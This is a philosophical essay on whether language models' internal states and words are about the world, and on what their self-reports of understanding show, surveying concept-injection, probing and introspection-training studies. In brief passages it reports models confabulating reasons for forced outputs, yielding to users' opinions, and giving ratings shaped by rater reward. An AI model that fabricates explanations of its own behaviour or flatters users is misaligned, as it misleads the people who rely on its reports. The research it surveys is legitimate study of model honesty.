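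This is why a trained model is not a Swampman. Wheeler describes Swampman's real counterpart, an accidental duplicate of a language model that nobody had trained on human writing. The duplicate would produce the same sentences, but they would not be truths. An ordinary model has the history that the duplicate lacks. But hearts also have a history and aren't about anything, so it matters which functions training gives the model.

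### Weasels or text

In the first stage of training, feedback depends entirely on text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer, but it is still the best prediction of what people will write. Likewise, if most writers repeated a false story about weasels, training would favor the false story. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that internal states at this stage represent which words occur together, not the world.

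Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. Some grasp of physics, for instance, would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. They cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program could determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited this activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

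So the model had internal states that tracked the board, and it used them. But the position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves in a way that facts about weasels don't follow from what people write about them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that the model may choose its moves by thousands of separate rules instead of a few general ones.

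Other experiments concern things outside the text. Models trained only on text arrange color words internally in a way that partly matches how similar the colors look. Williams warns that this match could be a side effect of how people use color words, which also reflects the similarities between colors. The model may be relying on that pattern of use alone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that a match between internal states and the world does not show that the states represent the world.

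On Millikan's theory, a frog's signal means "fly" because flies fed its ancestors. In prediction training, predicting the next word correctly plays the role of being fed, and this happens whether or not the text is true. A longer explanation of why the predictions succeed would include weasels, since writers agree about weasels largely because of what weasels are like. But Normal conditions belong to the minimal explanation, which can apparently stop at the text. It is therefore doubtful that prediction training alone produces states about weasels.

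### Consumers inside and outside the model

The consumer of an internal state is whatever later processing uses it, and there is good evidence of such use. Williams describes work by Jack Merullo and colleagues on how models answer questions about capital cities. The model adds a particular set of numbers to its internal code, and its answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers to the code for China, the model produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, later processing was clearly using the result.

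Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears for different descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. When researchers forced the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz compare how the pattern unifies descriptions with what Millikan calls "same-tracking". It also resembles coidentifying, since the model treats many descriptions as descriptions of the same thing.

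These results show that models use such states, but not that the states are about bridges or weasels. During prediction training, the later processing succeeds when it gets the next word right, whether or not there is a bridge. But a person who follows a model's directions to a bridge will get there only if the bridge is where the directions put it. Readers use the model's words and never its internal states, so their success matters to what those states are about only if something connects that success to the states.

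Later reward training might make that connection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) argues that models trained on human feedback can have internal states that are about the world. When raters prefer true answers, training favors whatever inside the model helped produce them. Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training could determine whether a model has meaningful states, when most of its abilities come from learning to predict text. But abilities don't determine meaning on Millikan's theory, which implies that Swampman has no thoughts even though he behaves exactly like the person he duplicates.

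The raters are a bigger problem, because if they believe that weasels are rodents, they will reward the model for saying so. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that later training directs the model's internal states toward human beliefs instead of the world. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly objects that a model only borrows its connection to the world from its raters.

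But children also learn words from adults who are sometimes wrong. Developers presumably rely on raters because raters are often right, and if so, their accuracy may partly explain why this training works. The connection is more direct when an automatic grader runs a program the model has written, because the reward then depends on whether the program works, whereas nobody checks statements about weasels against actual weasels.

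Even if the raters were accurate, we would still need to show that a state concerning weasels helped to earn the rewards. Perhaps few of the rated answers mentioned weasels. If training selected a general mechanism for keeping track of things, the state could instead have a derived function, like the chameleon's pattern on an unfamiliar surface. That is a reasonable hypothesis about models with this later training, but the experiments so far don't establish it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say explicitly that they are not claiming that models understand language or know what they mean.

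These philosophers all argue from the history of words, how a model uses its states, or how people designed and trained it. Asking the model would not settle these disputes. Wheeler did ask ChatGPT how it uses its training text, and cited the answers. When Wheeler asked why those answers should be reliable, ChatGPT replied that they came from published documents about language models, not from introspection. Wheeler's accidental duplicate would have given the same reply, although it had never learned from any documents.

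## What a language model's reports of understanding are evidence of

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, reports conversations from November 2023 in which ChatGPT 3.5 both claimed and denied understanding. It answered that it could "generate and understand texts" and then that it lacked "true comprehension or awareness". When asked whether training might have given it some grasp of the world, it claimed "an understanding of many topics" and then denied that this was true understanding. Lyre suspects that OpenAI had trained the system to avoid any hint of consciousness or personhood. The denials also confuse meaning with consciousness, since a system's words and states could have meaning whether or not it is conscious. Lyre concludes from theories of meaning that language models do understand language in an elementary way, and if he is right, the denials were false.

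*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that apparent introspection in language models is often an illusion. The models learned from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can produce similar descriptions without examining their own internal states.

An answer is evidence of understanding only if a model that understands is more likely to give it than one that doesn't. If human raters reward "I lack true comprehension" because it sounds modest, they will reward it equally in both models, so this training doesn't make the answer more likely in one than in the other. The same is true if they reward a confident "yes." Even a true report can provide no evidence. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because developers trained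 it to, rather than because it inspected its own structure. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that ordinary training gives models no direct feedback about their internal states. Any link between reports and states therefore has to arise indirectly, and researchers have to look for it.

### Reports and what an outsider could guess

People usually know that they are hungry without watching how they behave around food. Philosophers call this "privileged access", and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain why it matters for language models. If an outsider could work out the same answer from the same text, a model's report is no special evidence about its internal states.

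Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models for privileged access. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences. They also asked the model directly, for example, which sentence was better English. The models did well by both methods, but the preferences measured by the two methods correlated only weakly, at most 0.25. More importantly, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from different random starting numbers. A second experiment, about which of two words better continues a text, had the same outcome.

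A model can answer questions about grammar correctly without drawing on the knowledge it uses to write. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

Researchers also disagree about how much introspection requires. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes help cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require the report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with equal or less computation. They tested models on their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Models could appear to introspect on it, but they judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

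An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), had a more favorable result. Models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same facts about that behavior. But they failed on some questions about longer answers and had no advantage in predicting when they would give in to a user's opinion.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey's approach was to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changed too. He counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

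- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence runs inside the model and not through text the model has already written.
- The model registers that it is in the state before it says so, instead of just feeling a push toward a certain word.

Lindsey used a technique called concept injection. To get a pattern for "ocean", he recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, just before it answered a request to talk about the ocean. He then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

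Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, it denied noticing anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

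In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread", a word unrelated to the conversation. When asked about it afterwards, the model called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" earlier, the model tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The reports in both experiments depended on internal states, but the model could still invent the explanation it gave with a report. Lindsey says his evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect.

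### Detecting something unusual

The models may be detecting only that something is odd. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models, which could detect an injection but not reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong answers were often common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and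 Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Other results suggest that models detect more than oddness. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose responses normally denied any injection, although its internal activity showed clear signs of one. When the prompt included a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its responses also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, about a third of the 3.2 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly.

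Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how such a report comes about. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Three small models named the right place in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials.

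The researchers then looked at attention heads, components that move information between places in a text. A group of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads influenced which place it named. When they redirected the router heads to another place, the models often named that place instead. Random patterns of the same size did not produce accurate reports, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance.

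The disagreement is partly about what counts as "introspection". Zou and colleagues think that detecting an unusual state can be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a model that represents its own states as states. In their example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large. The rule would be reliable, but it needn't represent anything about the model's processing. The gate and router heads show how an injection can lead to a correct answer, but they don't show that the model does more than follow such a rule.

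### Questions that change the answer

Outside the laboratory, developers ask models about their states without injecting those states first. Anthropic's welfare assessments, for example, ask models to rate their own sentiment. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight small and medium-sized models. They trained probes, which are simple measures of a model's activations, for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. During 100 conversations with each model, they compared the probes' readings with the model's ratings of itself on a scale from 0 to 9.

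The ratings barely reflected the model's state before the question. Where there was a clear positive link, a probe reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for a reading taken just as the model began to answer. Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response shifted it by as much.

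Pushing the activations along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings depended partly on the model's internal activations. But a rating matched the probe for its own state better than it matched the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases. The models were small, and the probes may have measured the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate inner state.

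Understanding a word is more like a lasting ability than a mood, so asking about it is less likely to change it. The result matters more for a claim such as "I understood your last message", which is about what happened before the question.

### Training for accurate reports

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate reports, developers could try rewarding them directly. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal quantities such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. The models' reports became accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match. The models had learned to work out the usual value from other clues, which the researchers call "causal bypass".

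The researchers largely fixed this by changing the values during training and rewarding the model for reporting the changed ones, but the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. For single neurons, the "report" was a number that an added component read from the model's last layer, which is very different from a sentence about understanding.

Geiping trained models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check. Some models send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and one question was which expert had ranked highest for a given word. In a model with 256 experts per layer, a guess would rarely be right. Models learned to answer several kinds of question like this without losing other abilities.

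The best evidence for self-reports comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters, for instance between washing machines, according to hidden random preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight it gave to features such as noise and price, which they had not trained it to report. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations reached 0.92 and 0.83.

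The model couldn't have guessed its preferences from common sense, because they were random, and it couldn't see its earlier choices. The researchers also compared which parts of the trained network mattered for choosing and for reporting. The parts overlapped much more in models with accurate reports, which suggests that the choices and the reports had a common cause. Smaller models learned to choose well without learning to report accurately, so good behavior doesn't guarantee accurate reports.

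A model's report can therefore be evidence about how it makes decisions. But these reports described dispositions that anyone could check by watching the model choose. "I understand 'weasel'" is partly a claim of this kind, since it implies the model can use the word properly. It also implies the model's thought is about weasels, which is harder to check.

### Detecting a state and knowing what it means

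None of these experiments shows that a detected state is about anything, because the experimenters supply the label. Lindsey calls a pattern "ocean" because it came from a request about the ocean, and he counts the model's report as correct if it names the ocean. He admits that the pattern may mean something else to the model. When he injected random patterns, or reversed ones with no obvious meaning, the model still sometimes reported noticing a word, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania".

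Singh and colleagues cite Millikan among the philosophers who disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they leave the question open. Her argument suggests a thought experiment in which a researcher makes a "phlogiston" pattern in the same way as an "oxygen" pattern. A model might detect both equally well. Perfect scores would show that it can tell the patterns apart and match them with words, but one pattern would still be about a substance that doesn't exist. Similarly, a model with a single pattern for both Dr. Peterses could correctly report which pattern was active without showing that it had confused two men. Even a report that took its content directly from the pattern, like Burge's self-verifying thoughts, would have no content if the pattern had none.

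Millikan's theory also raises doubts about what the detector represents. Lindsey notes that his models never encountered injected concepts in training, so the mechanism that detects them must have developed for something else. Perhaps it helped models detect words that didn't fit the text. If so, its signal would mean something like "this doesn't fit" even when an injection triggered it, just as the frog's signal means "fly" even when a pellet triggers it. The report "I detect an injected thought" would then be more specific than the signal behind it.

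A model trained to detect injections is a different case, because detecting them is part of its history. Singh and colleagues mention a Qwen model that learned to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Its detector could have the function of signaling injections, but that wouldn't settle what the injected patterns are about.

### Testing use

One can make a model use a concept instead of asking whether it understands the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to recognize examples, produce new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

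The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, the models failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. When they had to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

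The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, which were impressive façades with nothing behind them. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognize one, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a model that defines a concept correctly and says "I understand" may still be unable to apply it.

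The method still applies to current models, but the failure rates may not, since all seven models tested date from early 2025 or before. The method resembles Millikan's test by agreement because it compares several ways of applying one concept, though all of those ways may involve only text. A model could use "phlogiston" flawlessly, as a good eighteenth-century chemist could, and the word would still refer to nothing. Swampman would also pass such a test. Tests of use are better evidence of ability than self-reports are, but they can't replace an account of what the words and states are about.

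### Human self-reports

People's reports about their own minds are often unreliable too. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that people invent explanations for their own behavior and may judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it seems. Lindsey describes something similar in a language model, where the mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar appears to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. Martorell and Bianchi point to evidence that reporting an emotion can change a person's emotional response. Comsa and Shanahan note that some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people have immediate, privileged access to their own minds.

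Millikan's argument applies to people as well as models. Better introspection wouldn't have helped the chemists who believed in phlogiston, because their mistake wasn't about what was going on in their minds.

We still have reason to take most people seriously when they say they understand a word, partly because of how they learned to say it. A child who claims to know what a weasel is may have to pick one out in a picture, and an adult will object if the child picks a squirrel. Corrections like this connect the claim to an ability. Developers can do something similar with models. Lindsey describes studies that trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, or to decline questions they would get wrong. If that training works, a model's "I know this" is evidence that its answer will be right. It wouldn't be if raters had only rewarded the model for sounding confident or modest.
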